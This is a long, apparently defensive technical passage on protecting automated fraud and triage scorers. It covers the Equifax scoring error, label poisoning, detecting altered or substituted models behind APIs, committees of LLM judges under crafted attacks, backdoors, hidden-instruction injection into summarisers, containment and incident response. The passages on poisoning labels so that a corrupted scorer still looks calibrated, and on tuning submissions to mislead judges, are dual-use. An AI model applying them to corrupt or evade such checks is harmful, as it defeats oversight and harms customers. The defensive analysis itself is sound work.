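National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) cites an industry source who had seen what Equifax told resellers. According to that source, about 12% of mortgage scores from the server had changed, most by 10 points or less and fewer than 1% by more than 20. Equifax's analysis, cited by the CFPB, found that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 had a drop of 25 points or more. Equifax (2022) had earlier said that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more, a figure that may include scores that rose. The company expected few credit decisions to change, but the CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have been offered worse terms.

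Equifax began investigating on 22 March, five days after the change, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). It partly fixed the problem on 6 April and finished on 8 April. The settlement does not explain what prompted the investigation, though Equifax's *Credit Score Coding Issue Fixed* says the company found the fault itself. Wrong scores went out for more than two weeks after the investigation began. Lenders learned of the problem around 20 May, six weeks after the repair. These lenders included JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, according to a newspaper investigation that Fortune (2022) summarised.

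The population stability index would probably not have raised an alarm. Even if the affected 12% were spread evenly over ten equal bands and each score fell by a whole band, which exaggerates most of the changes, the index would be only 0.003. Re-scoring would have worked far better, since scoring 25 random mortgage files with both the old and the new code would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one difference. A known-answer test could also have worked if the test case depended on a date and somebody updated the expected score each day. But this compromise is easier to detect than that of the attacker who alters 20 of the bank's 100,000 payments, which changes 0.02% of the scores, a share 600 times smaller than 12%.

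The CFPB found that Equifax had introduced "test code" into a live scoring server and lacked adequate procedures for updating its code. It called the error an unfair practice because consumers could not have avoided the harm. The CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covers failures in how Equifax handled disputes and identity theft. Pennsylvania's settlement requires the company to train its developers and to review, before release, any code that might lower credit scores. The settlement does not specifically require Equifax to monitor live scores, although the company says it has added some monitoring.

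Equifax paid Pennsylvania $485,000 and agreed to pay New York $725,000 (National Mortgage News, *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*). By March 2024, dozens of lenders and insurers had compensated customers and recovered the cost from Equifax (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax*, 2024). A $100 million class-action settlement covering about 4 million people received preliminary approval in August 2026. The final hearing is set for 22 January 2027 (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Equifax denies wrongdoing.

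### How false outcomes corrupt the next version

Outcomes become the labels for the next version of the scorer, so an attacker who can influence them can do lasting damage. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 payments with the same combination of facts, of which 650 were fraudulent. A calibrated model scores such payments at 0.65, and the bank sends them to a reviewer. If someone changes 100 of the fraud labels to honest, the retrained model scores them at 0.55, and the bank releases them all. The dishonest labelling worker described earlier could change 200 labels, twice as many as needed.

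An attacker can influence labels without access to the database that holds them. If the supposed victim of a fraud is an accomplice who never complains, the bank records the payment as legitimate. False complaints cause legitimate payments to be labelled as fraud, which could raise the scores of later payments to a rival's business. A compromised scorer also corrupts the labels, because the frauds it releases look legitimate until somebody reports them. If the bank retrains before those reports arrive, the new version may learn the attacker's false scores, and repairing the old scorer won't correct the new one.

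Comparing scores with outcomes doesn't reveal the compromise when the recorded outcomes are false too. The retrained model scores the payments at 0.55 and 55% of them are recorded as fraudulent, so the calibration looks perfect. Reviewers also stop seeing these payments, so they no longer produce labels that might correct the error. Language-model judges have a similar weakness. As Al Masoud and colleagues explain, developers commonly test a judge by its agreement with human ratings, often treated as the gold standard. A dishonest rater who supplies both the training and the test ratings could therefore make a corrupted judge look accurate.

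The bank needs some test labels from a separate source. Its own investigators could contact the customers behind 200 payments of this kind. They would find a fraud rate near 65%, about three standard errors above the new model's score. The bank could also wait until most complaints have arrived before training on recent payments. Finally, it could run the old and new versions on the same cases before deploying the new one. A whole group of payments that moves from review to release should then stand out.

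### Detecting a changed model behind an interface

A bank that rents its scorer usually has no clean copy, so it must infer any change from the scorer's answers and may not notice one for a long time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to one model and went undetected for weeks. It also cites three incidents that year in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the instructions given to xAI's chatbot, Grok.

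Their own method uses prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost exactly tied. A language model gives each possible next token a score and, at the lowest randomness setting, normally returns the one with the highest score. If two tokens tie for the highest score, rounding and small variations in the computation can change which one the model returns, so repeated requests return both. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model returns only one.

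To find test prompts, the researchers send short random inputs three times each and keep those that produce different answers. On most services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. They then record 50 answers to each of five prompts as a baseline, and each later check needs 15 requests. In tests on nine open models, a changed model had a 90% chance of looking more different from its baseline than an unchanged one. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $2.20. The best rival method that also used only the returned text reached 88%, at a cost of $67.

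This approach might reveal some backdoors even if none of the test prompts contain the trigger. If an attacker adds a backdoor by further training after the bank has recorded its baseline, the new weights may break ties on unrelated prompts. Chauvin and colleagues detected a single step of further training almost as well as larger changes, but they don't report a test on backdoors. The method can't detect a backdoor that was already there when the bank recorded the baseline, or software that alters chosen scores after an unchanged model has returned them.

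Probabilities make small changes to a model easier to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected a single step of further training using a one-token prompt and the probabilities of a one-token answer. Jev also returns probabilities, so a bank could repeat the same request and compare them, allowing for their normal variation.

But random one-token prompts look nothing like real requests, so a dishonest provider could recognise them. To avoid this, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test without recognisable query patterns, described in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and ranks each answer from the service among the copy's answers to the same question. If the models are identical, every rank is equally likely.

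A provider can make model substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that needs 200 ordinary requests and a local copy of the advertised model. The test measures how improbable each answer is under that model, compared with what the model would typically write. Honest providers choose different settings, which shift all the measurements together, so the test adjusts for that shift before counting the answers that remain far outside the normal range. In one setup, more than seven such answers in 200 triggered an alarm.

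The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. The requests cost under 16 cents. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, as served on its developer's own platform. On long answers, it caught this substitute at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced.

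Mei and colleagues also tried an adapted version of Zhu's test, which caught none of the 10% substitutions in its main trials with 200 requests. But they had set its alarm level to tolerate a wide range of settings an honest provider might use, so this result is weak evidence of how the test performs when the auditor knows the provider's settings.

### Telling an attack from drift

Most alarms will have innocent causes. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, a rate of more than two changes per service per year. One provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, a switch to a different model. A bank that detects a change should therefore ask the vendor about updates before it suspects an attack.

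Where the bank has a clean copy of the scorer and its own records, several checks can help to separate the causes.

| Check | Drift | Software fault | Attack on a few payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy, run on the original records | Same scores | Many different scores | A few different scores |
| Facts of current payments | Gradual change across many customers | No unusual change | Little overall change |
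| Start of the problem | Usually gradual | Often a software release | Sometimes an unapproved change or unusual login |
| People who benefit | No clear pattern | No clear pattern | A few linked accounts |

None of these checks is conclusive alone. A new fraud gang can cause sudden drift and send all its money to a few accounts. The clean copy may contain the same backdoor.

The bank also needs to know how much legitimate systems vary. When Mei and colleagues left certain legitimate settings out of their calibration, their test wrongly flagged the model developer's own service 26.9% of the time. The test also flagged another service, which added its own instructions to customers' requests, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The provider had disclosed this practice, so it was hardly an attack, but the test would still have detected a real departure from the bank's declared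 procedure if that procedure did not include those instructions.

Identifying a substitute model calls for similar caution. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers of well-known language models. One Google model correctly answered 83.82% of the questions on a medical test through the official service but only about 37% through the resellers. Of 24 models the resellers offered, 11 failed a test meant to identify the model from its answers. Zhang and colleagues treat a drop in accuracy as evidence that the models differ, but not of why. They say that even a match with another specific model supports substitution but doesn't prove it. Unofficial resellers are a poor guide to the vendors a bank would normally use.

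Suppose the bank finds too many complaints about payments that scored 0.04, and a clean copy of the model gives the same scores. Investigators can look for a harmless detail that these payments share and ordinary payments rarely have, then score the payments again without it. If the scores jump to 0.95, a change in customers' behaviour can't explain the low scores, because only that detail has changed. The model might still have learned the association from an accidental pattern in the training data, so the investigators should find out who supplied the examples containing the detail.

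## Using several scorers instead of one

Most of the checks in the previous section find a false score only after the bank has acted on it. A bank that runs three scorers on every payment and combines their results might make the right decision even when one is corrupt. This argument assumes that an attacker can corrupt one scorer, that corrupting one does not make the others more likely to be corrupt, and that the combining rule ignores a minority.

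Suppose each scorer has a 5% chance of being corrupt in a given year. If the three are independent, the chance that two or more are corrupt is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73%

If three scorers each have a 5% chance of being corrupted, independently of one another, the chance of losing the majority is 0.73%, about a seventh of the risk with one scorer. Now suppose two of the five percentage points come from attacks on a supplier that all three scorers share, and that such an attack corrupts all of them at once. The chance of losing the majority rises to about 2.3%, nearly all of it from the supplier. Adding more scorers from the same supplier would barely help. With five, an attacker must corrupt three, and the risk falls from 0.73% to 0.12% if the scorers are independent but only from 2.3% to 2.0% if they share the supplier.

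These probabilities are invented, but with any others, adding scorers would still do little to reduce the risk once a shared cause accounts for most of it.

### Mean, median and majority vote

Suppose two uncompromised scorers give a fraudulent payment 0.95 and 0.93, and a compromised one gives it 0.05. If the bank uses the mean, 0.64, it holds the payment for review instead of blocking it. If it uses the median, 0.93, or a majority vote on the action, it blocks the payment.

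One corrupt scorer out of three can shift the mean by at most a third if scores run from 0 to 1, but by any amount if the scale has no limits. For example, an operator might average the z values of three logistic regressions before converting the result to a score. If the honest values are 2.9 and 2.6 and the corrupt scorer returns −50, the median is still 2.6, but the mean is −14.8, which converts to a score of practically 0.

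When an attacker controls one of three scorers, the median score always stays within the range of the two honest scores. If the honest scores are a and b, with a ≤ b, and the attacker's score is c, the median is a if c is below a, b if c is above b, and c otherwise.

This protects the bank only when the honest scorers agree. If they give a fraud 0.95 and 0.55, the attacker can make the median 0.55, and the bank releases the money. An attacker who controls one of three scorers therefore succeeds whenever either honest scorer would have released the payment. If each honest scorer independently misses 10% of frauds, the attacker succeeds 19% of the time. (If they always missed the same frauds, it would be 10%.) Three honest scorers would together miss 2.8%. Three scorers, one of them corrupt, can thus do worse than a single honest scorer, though much better than a single corrupt one.

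With only two possible actions, a majority vote gives the same result as applying the threshold to the median score. With three, the votes can split evenly between block, hold and release, whereas the median score would still result in a hold. Using the median requires comparable scores, so the bank has to calibrate each scorer first.

A bank that mainly fears false low scores could instead use the highest of the three scores. A thief would then have to corrupt all three scorers, and the chance of that is about 0.01% if they are independent and 2.0% with the shared supplier. But if each scorer wrongly flagged a different 1% of sound payments, the bank would have almost 3,000 false alarms a day for reviewers who can handle only 900 cases. Someone who wanted to block a rival's payments would also have an easier task, because they would need to corrupt only one scorer.

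### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a vote among the versions is meant to hide a mistake in any one of them. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with a trusted version's.

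Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

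Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programs were short and written by students, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, but the basic finding has held up. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected.

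Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counted between 424 and 426 joint failures within each language. There were only 429 such cases overall, so at least 416 of them must have defeated two or more programs in every language. Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote of three.

These experiments measured accidental errors, but the bank also needs to know whether deliberate corruption of one scorer would be independent of corruption of the others. Nobody has measured that, and testing is unlikely to settle it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence in software that must almost never fail. Corruption is also too rare to observe in a test. The bank can, however,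 list everything its scorers share, such as a base model, training labels, a hosting company or an administrator's password. Even models from different vendors are not independent if every request goes through the same gateway.

### Shared errors among language models

Errors by uncompromised scorers still matter. A crafted submission exploits them, and in a committee of three, one corrupt scorer and one mistaken scorer form a majority.

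*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On a résumé-rating task, two models' deviations from human ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure may be too high, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

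Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Together, the nine were right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% expected if they were independent.

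Some of those errors are debatable. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Many items were ambiguous, and the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. But Kohli also tested the judges on pairs of answers with a fixed correct choice, and on those pairs the nine judges were worth only 2.0 votes.

Choosing models from different makers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, it is

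p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one set of tests, which used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26. If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, this would reduce the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the same family but lowering each checker's error rate to 7% would do more, reducing joint errors to 2.8%. The measured benefit of mixing families was proportionally smaller with one type of classifier, where joint errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and absent with another, where they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

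For larger committees, even the correlations between pairs can lead to an underestimate of how often all the scorers fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right answer. The correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a joint failure. An operator should still count how often all its scorers fail together on its own labelled cases.

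Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial check for operators without labels. The bank could ask each scorer, in separate requests, whether a payment is fraudulent and whether it is legitimate. If two scorers answer yes to both questions, they share an error, whether or not the payment is fraudulent. The check misses scorers that are consistently wrong, such as those that answer yes to "legitimate" and no to "fraudulent" for a fraudulent payment.

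### Committees of judges against crafted submissions

Maloyan also tested committees of judges from different model families against the automated search described earlier, the strongest attack in the thesis.

| Judges in the committee | Attack success rate | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.4% | 6.8 |
| 5 | 26.8% | 6.1 |
| 7 | 19.3% | 5.5 |

Seven judges lowered the attack success rate by 24 percentage points compared with Claude 3 Opus alone, against which 42.9% of attacks succeeded. The thesis's figure of about 55 points is a comparison with Gemma-3-4B, the weakest single judge. A committee of three is not clearly better than Claude 3 Opus alone, and an operator who has one good judge would need a committee of at least five to see a definite benefit.

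Voting alone can't explain these results. If an attack succeeds against each independent judge more than half the time, it succeeds even more often against a majority vote. A vote among three independent judges as weak as Gemma-3-4B would be wrong 83% of the time. Even against seven independent judges as good as Claude 3 Opus, 35% of attacks would succeed, compared with the 19.3% measured. Maloyan thinks this is probably because a text tuned to one model works less well on the others. In preliminary experiments, committees of models from a single family gained much less.

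If that explanation is right, the protection depends on the attacker being unable to tune a text against the whole committee. An attacker who could submit many versions and see the combined verdict might find one that misleads most of the members. Many models also share some weaknesses. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which short phrases developed on small models reliably raised large judges' scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges of harmful chatbot replies under attack. Many did little better than chance, and averaging several of them did not correct their systematic failures.

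The wording of the judges' instructions may matter as much as the choice of models. In a benchmark in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues, changing the prompt template alone could shift a judge's resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points. A committee whose members all use the same template may therefore share a weakness that the operator could remove just by changing the template.

### What a committee costs

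More scorers give an attacker more targets. If each of three scorers has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 14%. Taking the median of the three scores can tolerate one corrupt scorer, but one is enough for an attacker who wants to read customers' data. The software that combines the scores is also a new target, and an attacker who alters it doesn't need to corrupt any scorer. Knight and Leveson point out that even in hardware, redundancy can lower a system's reliability because it adds components that can fail.

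Maloyan estimates that running seven judges in parallel adds little to the response time, but they use about seven times the computing. Waiting for every scorer also makes delays more frequent. With three scorers, each independently late on 1% of payments, about 3% of decisions will be late. Going ahead without the late scorer is risky because the median of two scores is their mean, so an attacker who controls one scorer and can knock another offline has half the weight in the result. With only two scores available, the bank should use the higher one.

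Someone also has to settle disagreements between scorers. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that each ran two different programs. On the Airbus A310, the system controlling the slats and flaps disconnected if the programs disagreed for too long, and the crew could land safely without it. On a Swedish railway, disagreement turned the signals red. Both systems had a safe state they could stay in for a while. The bank can hold a payment, but if its scorers disagreed on 2% of payments, it would have 2,000 cases a day to review and only 900 review slots.

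Disagreement may be much more common than that on difficult material. In Kohli's main test, at least one of the nine judges dissented on 681 of 1,000 items. The bank could settle most disputes with the median score and send reviewers only the payments that one scorer would block and another would release. An attacker who controlled a scorer could still create such disputes to fill the reviewers' queue.

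### When a different kind of check protects more

A second copy of the same model helps if someone tampers with one server, but it does much less about the model's own mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Votes of five achieved 44% of the improvement they would have given if the programs had failed independently, and under 30% when one model had written all five. The study tested programs rather than scores, but it suggests that a second copy of a scorer adds little protection against the model's own mistakes.

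What the bank should add depends on the attack it fears.

| Attack | Second copy of the model | Another vendor's model | Simple rule on the original record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with one server | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Backdoor in the approved model | No help | Helps, unless the models share a base or training data | Helps |
| False labels in the bank's training data | No help | Helps if the vendor did not train on them | Helps |
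| Altered extraction software | No help if it reads the same extracted facts | No help if it reads the same extracted facts | Helps |
| Instructions hidden in a document | No help | Helps in part | Helps if the rule ignores free text |

One scorer, used alongside the model, might be a rule that holds any payment above $10,000 to an account the customer has never paid before. The rule has no training data to poison and no weights to hide a backdoor in, and an auditor can read all of it. It must take the amount and the payee from the original payment order, or altered extraction software could give false values to both the rule and the model.

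Such a rule can protect about as well as a committee of similar models. Suppose the bank keeps its single scorer, which has a 5% chance of being corrupt, and the rule covers half of all attempted thefts. If an attacker corrupts the scorer but not the rule, the rule still stops half of the thefts, so the chance that corruption lets a given theft through is about 2.5%. That is close to the 2.3% for three scorers with a shared supplier, and the rule costs almost nothing to run.

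A thief who learns the rule will switch to payments it doesn't cover, so the 2.5% won't last. The thief would have to steal smaller amounts or use accounts the customer has already paid. The rule should apply to the total sent to a new account over several days, so that a thief can't avoid it by splitting one large theft into several small ones. In a language-model system, a rule can check only facts with a definite form, such as whether an applicant holds a required licence. No such rule exists for the quality of an essay or research proposal, so the operator has to choose between more judges and more human readers.

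## Limiting what a score can decide, and recovering afterwards

The $10,000 rule would stop half of the attempted thefts even if nobody knew the scorer was corrupt. It is a form of containment, which means limiting the harm a wrong score can do before anyone notices. The bank needs such limits because it can't be sure of finding every fault in a scorer, and most ways of detecting an attack take days or weeks.

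### Treating the score as untrusted

In 1987, Clark and Wilson proposed a model for protecting business records. Important data, such as account balances, may change only through certified procedures. Each person may run only certain procedures on certain data, and whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. Every procedure writes to a log that nobody can edit afterwards. A procedure that takes in untrusted data, such as something a customer typed, must either turn it into valid data or reject it.

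For the bank, it is safer to certify the decision rule, which is short enough to read, and treat the score as untrusted data. To certify the scorer as one of the procedures, the bank would have to show that it always behaves properly, which testing can't do, and repeat the certification after every round of training. Before acting on a score, the rule can check that it is a number between 0 and 1, that it came from the approved version of the model, and that it belongs to the current version of the payment record. These checks would catch a stale score but not a false score of 0.05, so the rule also has to limit the effect of any score that passes them.

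Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles of 1975 suggest how. One is least privilege, which means giving each program only the authority its job requires. The scorer's job is to spot suspicious payments, so it needs the power to stop a payment but not to release one that a fixed rule has stopped. If the possible actions run from release through hold to block, the bank can define the final action as

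action = the stricter of (action from the score, action from the fixed rules)

A score of 0.05 then can't release a $20,000 payment to a new account.

Another principle is that a system should refuse access unless some condition explicitly permits it. The bank's rule does the opposite, releasing every payment unless it scores at least 0.60. If the scorer crashes and the software records the missing score as 0, the bank releases the payment. A safer rule would release a payment only if it had a current score below 0.60 and met the fixed conditions. A mistake in that rule would tend to hold up honest payments, and customers would soon complain, whereas a mistake in the original rule tends to let frauds through, which the bank may not discover for weeks.

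A scorer that can only make the outcome stricter can still harm honest customers by blocking their payments. The bank normally blocks about 100 payments a day, give or take 10, so it could limit automatic blocks to 150 a day and hold any further flagged payments for a reviewer. An attacker who raised thousands of scores would still cause long delays, but the bank would refuse few honest payments outright.

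### Who can change the model and the thresholds

These limits don't protect against an engineer who can change both them and the scorer. Such an engineer could lower an accomplice's scores, then adjust the thresholds so that the daily totals still look normal. The bank should put one team in charge of the model and another in charge of the thresholds, caps and fixed rules. Neither team should control the logs or the list of known-answer tests.

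Each change to the model's weights, the extraction code, the rubric or the thresholds should also need a second person's approval. The bank can enforce this rule by having its servers load only versions signed by both people. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this kind of arrangement to a safe-deposit box that takes two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

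The second approver needs evidence to examine, such as the comparison described earlier of the old and new versions on the same payments. If 40 payments would change from block to release, and 30 of those are addressed to the same two accounts, the approver has a good reason to refuse.

Two-person approval can be dangerous in an emergency, when the bank may have to act within minutes. The bank could let any one of several people make the system stricter, for example by suspending automatic releases, but require two to loosen it again. A malicious employee acting alone could then interrupt payments but couldn't release a stolen one.

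### How much a cap saves

Suppose an attacker makes the scorer release 20 fraudulent payments a day, and the bank automatically releases only payments of up to $1,000. Each night the bank re-scores a random 1% of the day's payments with a clean copy of the model, which exposes any altered score in the sample. By the formula given earlier, the chance of detecting the attack is 18% each night. The attack therefore lasts 5.5 days on average and costs about $110,000.

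If the bank halves the cap to $500, the attacker can still steal as much each day by doubling the number of payments. But 40 altered payments are easier to find than 20, so the nightly chance of detection rises to 33%. The attack then lasts three days on average, and the loss falls to about $60,000.

In general, if the cap is C, the attacker alters m payments a day, and q is the nightly chance of detection, the average loss is

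mC / q

At these rates, about 100 altered payments go out before one is picked in a 1% sample, however the attacker spaces them. The average loss is therefore roughly 100 times the cap, plus any other altered payments that go out before that night's check.

| Cap | Altered payments per day | Average days to detection | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 5.5 | $110,000 |
| $500 | 40 | 3.0 | $60,000 |
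| $1,000 | 500 | 1.0 | $500,000 |

The last row shows the main weakness of a cap on single payments. An attacker who expects to be caught within days can take everything on the first day, before the first check. The bank therefore also needs a daily limit, set slightly above the normal amount, on the total it releases automatically, for instance to accounts that are new to the customer. OWASP recommends a similar overall limit on queries to a model, because per-user limits don't stop attackers who spread their attempts over many accounts.

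Outcomes could also be much worse than these averages. At the original pace, about one attack in twenty would last more than 15 days and cost over $300,000. If the trusted scorer recognised only half of the altered scores it checked, the average loss would be about $210,000.

The bank can do better by choosing larger payments more often, without re-scoring more payments in total. Suppose the average released payment is $200. A 1% sample is then one check for every $20,000 released. If each payment's chance of selection is proportional to its amount, a $1,000 payment has a 5% chance instead of 1%. The attack with 20 payments a day now costs the bank about $31,000 on average, and splitting the same thefts into $500 payments makes almost no difference. Auditors use this method, called monetary-unit sampling, to check accounts.

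People should still review a few randomly chosen payments that the scorer rated safe, because a clean copy of the model would contain any backdoor that was in the approved version. The bank should select these payments on a system that the scorer's maintainers can't alter.

Caps also inconvenience honest customers. If 5% of the payments the bank now releases are above $1,000, the cap stops 4,950 a day, but the reviewers can handle only 900. The bank could instead ask customers to confirm these payments through a phone number it has had on file for months, since a thief who has taken over an account may have changed the number recently.

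Limits like these reduce the damage but don't prevent it. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) found that in a small simulation of financial decisions, attempts to influence the result, mostly by altering scores, succeeded 45.3% of the time on average even with every safeguard on.

### When the score is missing or in doubt

If the scorer stops working, the bank can fail open and release payments without a score, or fail closed and stop automatic release until it has a score it trusts. A one-hour outage affects about 4,200 payments, of which roughly 30 to 40 are fraudulent. Failing open lets those frauds through, while failing closed delays more than 4,100 honest payments.

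Let p be the share of payments that are fraudulent, L the loss from a fraud and d the cost of the delay to an honest customer. Failing closed is cheaper if

pL > (1 − p)d

With p at 0.8% and L at $500, this holds as long as the delay costs the average honest customer less than about $4. That seems likely for an hour but not for two days, because by then rent and wages start to arrive late. The bank could hold everything for the first few hours, then release small payments to accounts the customer has paid for years.

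Either choice gives somebody a reason to take the scorer offline. If the bank fails open, a thief can try to do so just before sending stolen payments. If it fails closed, an extortionist can do so to stop the bank's payments. Saltzer and Schroeder counted denying people the use of a system as a security violation, alongside stealing or altering its information, so a bank that refuses every payment isn't secure either.

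Delay can do much more harm in medicine. OWASP also lists emergency dispatch and medical triage as possible exceptions to query limits. Suppose a hospital uses a scorer to rank arriving patients by urgency, and the scorer fails with 60 people in the waiting room. Treating patients without a score as safe to wait could kill someone. Withholding the ranking isn't safe either, because a patient with internal bleeding gets worse in the meantime, so the hospital has no equivalent of turning railway signals red.

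Marking all 60 patients as urgent doesn't help, because the nurse still has to see them in some order. If a full assessment takes five minutes, one nurse needs five hours to assess everyone. Checking everyone for a short list of danger signs, at one minute each, would take an hour, and the nurse could send anyone with those signs straight to a doctor. The hospital should therefore prepare this check in advance and have staff practise it.

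The same check can limit a compromised scorer on ordinary days. The scorer could be allowed to move a patient ahead of the place the nurse's check gave them, but not behind it, so a false low score couldn't directly push a patient back. A false high score would still be dangerous because everyone waits for the same doctors, and moving one patient forward makes others wait longer. A harmless default is therefore harder to find in triage than at the bank, which can often find one for a single payment.

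### Stopping the damage without destroying the evidence

In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, and therefore recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before it goes into use. The plan has to work even if nobody knows whether there was an attack. Brennen's employer, In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, analyzed 169 AI incidents reported between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker.

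Official guidance on what to do after a compromise is still developing. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) covers security incidents in general. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adapts such advice to AI. NIST plans to update its guidance for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for the misuse and malfunction of AI. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a NIST presentation from May, covers AI both as the target of an attack and as a tool for deceiving people. A compromised scorer is a case of AI as the target.

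The bank's first step is to stop the decision rule from acting on the scores while leaving the scorer running. This ends the automatic releases and leaves the evidence in place. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, and this step lets the bank do so without releasing more stolen payments in the meantime.

The bank can do only 900 reviews a day, so it can't hold 99,000 payments for long. NIST advises considering how long a containment measure will last, and distinguishes between emergency workarounds lasting a few hours, temporary ones lasting up to two weeks, and permanent solutions. The bank might hold everything for the first few hours, then run on its fixed rules with a $200 cap while the investigation continues.

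Investigators sometimes prefer to leave an attack running to learn who is behind it. NIST recognises that this can produce more evidence, but warns that the attacker may use the time to break into other systems. It advises consulting the legal department first. In the example above, every extra day would also cost about $20,000.

The second step is to preserve the evidence. The bank should copy the model from both memory and the stored file. It should also copy the extraction and interpreting code, prompts, thresholds, change records and the scorer's raw responses. OWASP recommends suspending the automatic deletion of old logs.

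NIST recommends that investigators record what they do and restrict who can read or change those records, which is especially important if the suspect works at the bank. CoSAI adds that attackers can also target the AI tools used to analyse evidence. For example, a language model that summarises suspicious loan applications might follow instructions hidden in one of them. Investigators should run such tools in isolation and check important findings against the original evidence.

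### Choosing a version to trust

The third step is to return to a trusted version, which may not be the most recent one. NIST advises checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them. A valid signature does not prove that a version is safe, because the approved version may already have contained the fault.

Suppose the bank retrains its model every three months and discovers in November that 30 stolen payments scored 0.04. It scores those payments again with each stored version:

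| Version | Typical score for the stolen payments |
|---|---|
| January | 0.95 |
| April | 0.04 |
| July | 0.04 |
| October | 0.04 |

Going back to the July or April version would leave the fault in place, because it probably entered with the April version, through labels or examples added since January. The January version is better but could contain another backdoor that these payments don't trigger. It also wasn't trained on the kinds of fraud that appeared during the year, so the bank should use it with low caps while training a replacement.

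The bank has to restore everything the January version needs, including its thresholds. These may differ from October's because the same score can correspond to a different fraud rate in another version. If someone altered the extraction software, the bank has to restore that too.

### Dating the compromise

The fourth step is to find out when the false scores began, because that date determines which decisions the bank has to correct. If someone altered the scorer after approval, the bank can run its old payment records through a clean copy of the scorer and compare the results with the logged scores. The false scores began no later than the earliest unexplained difference.

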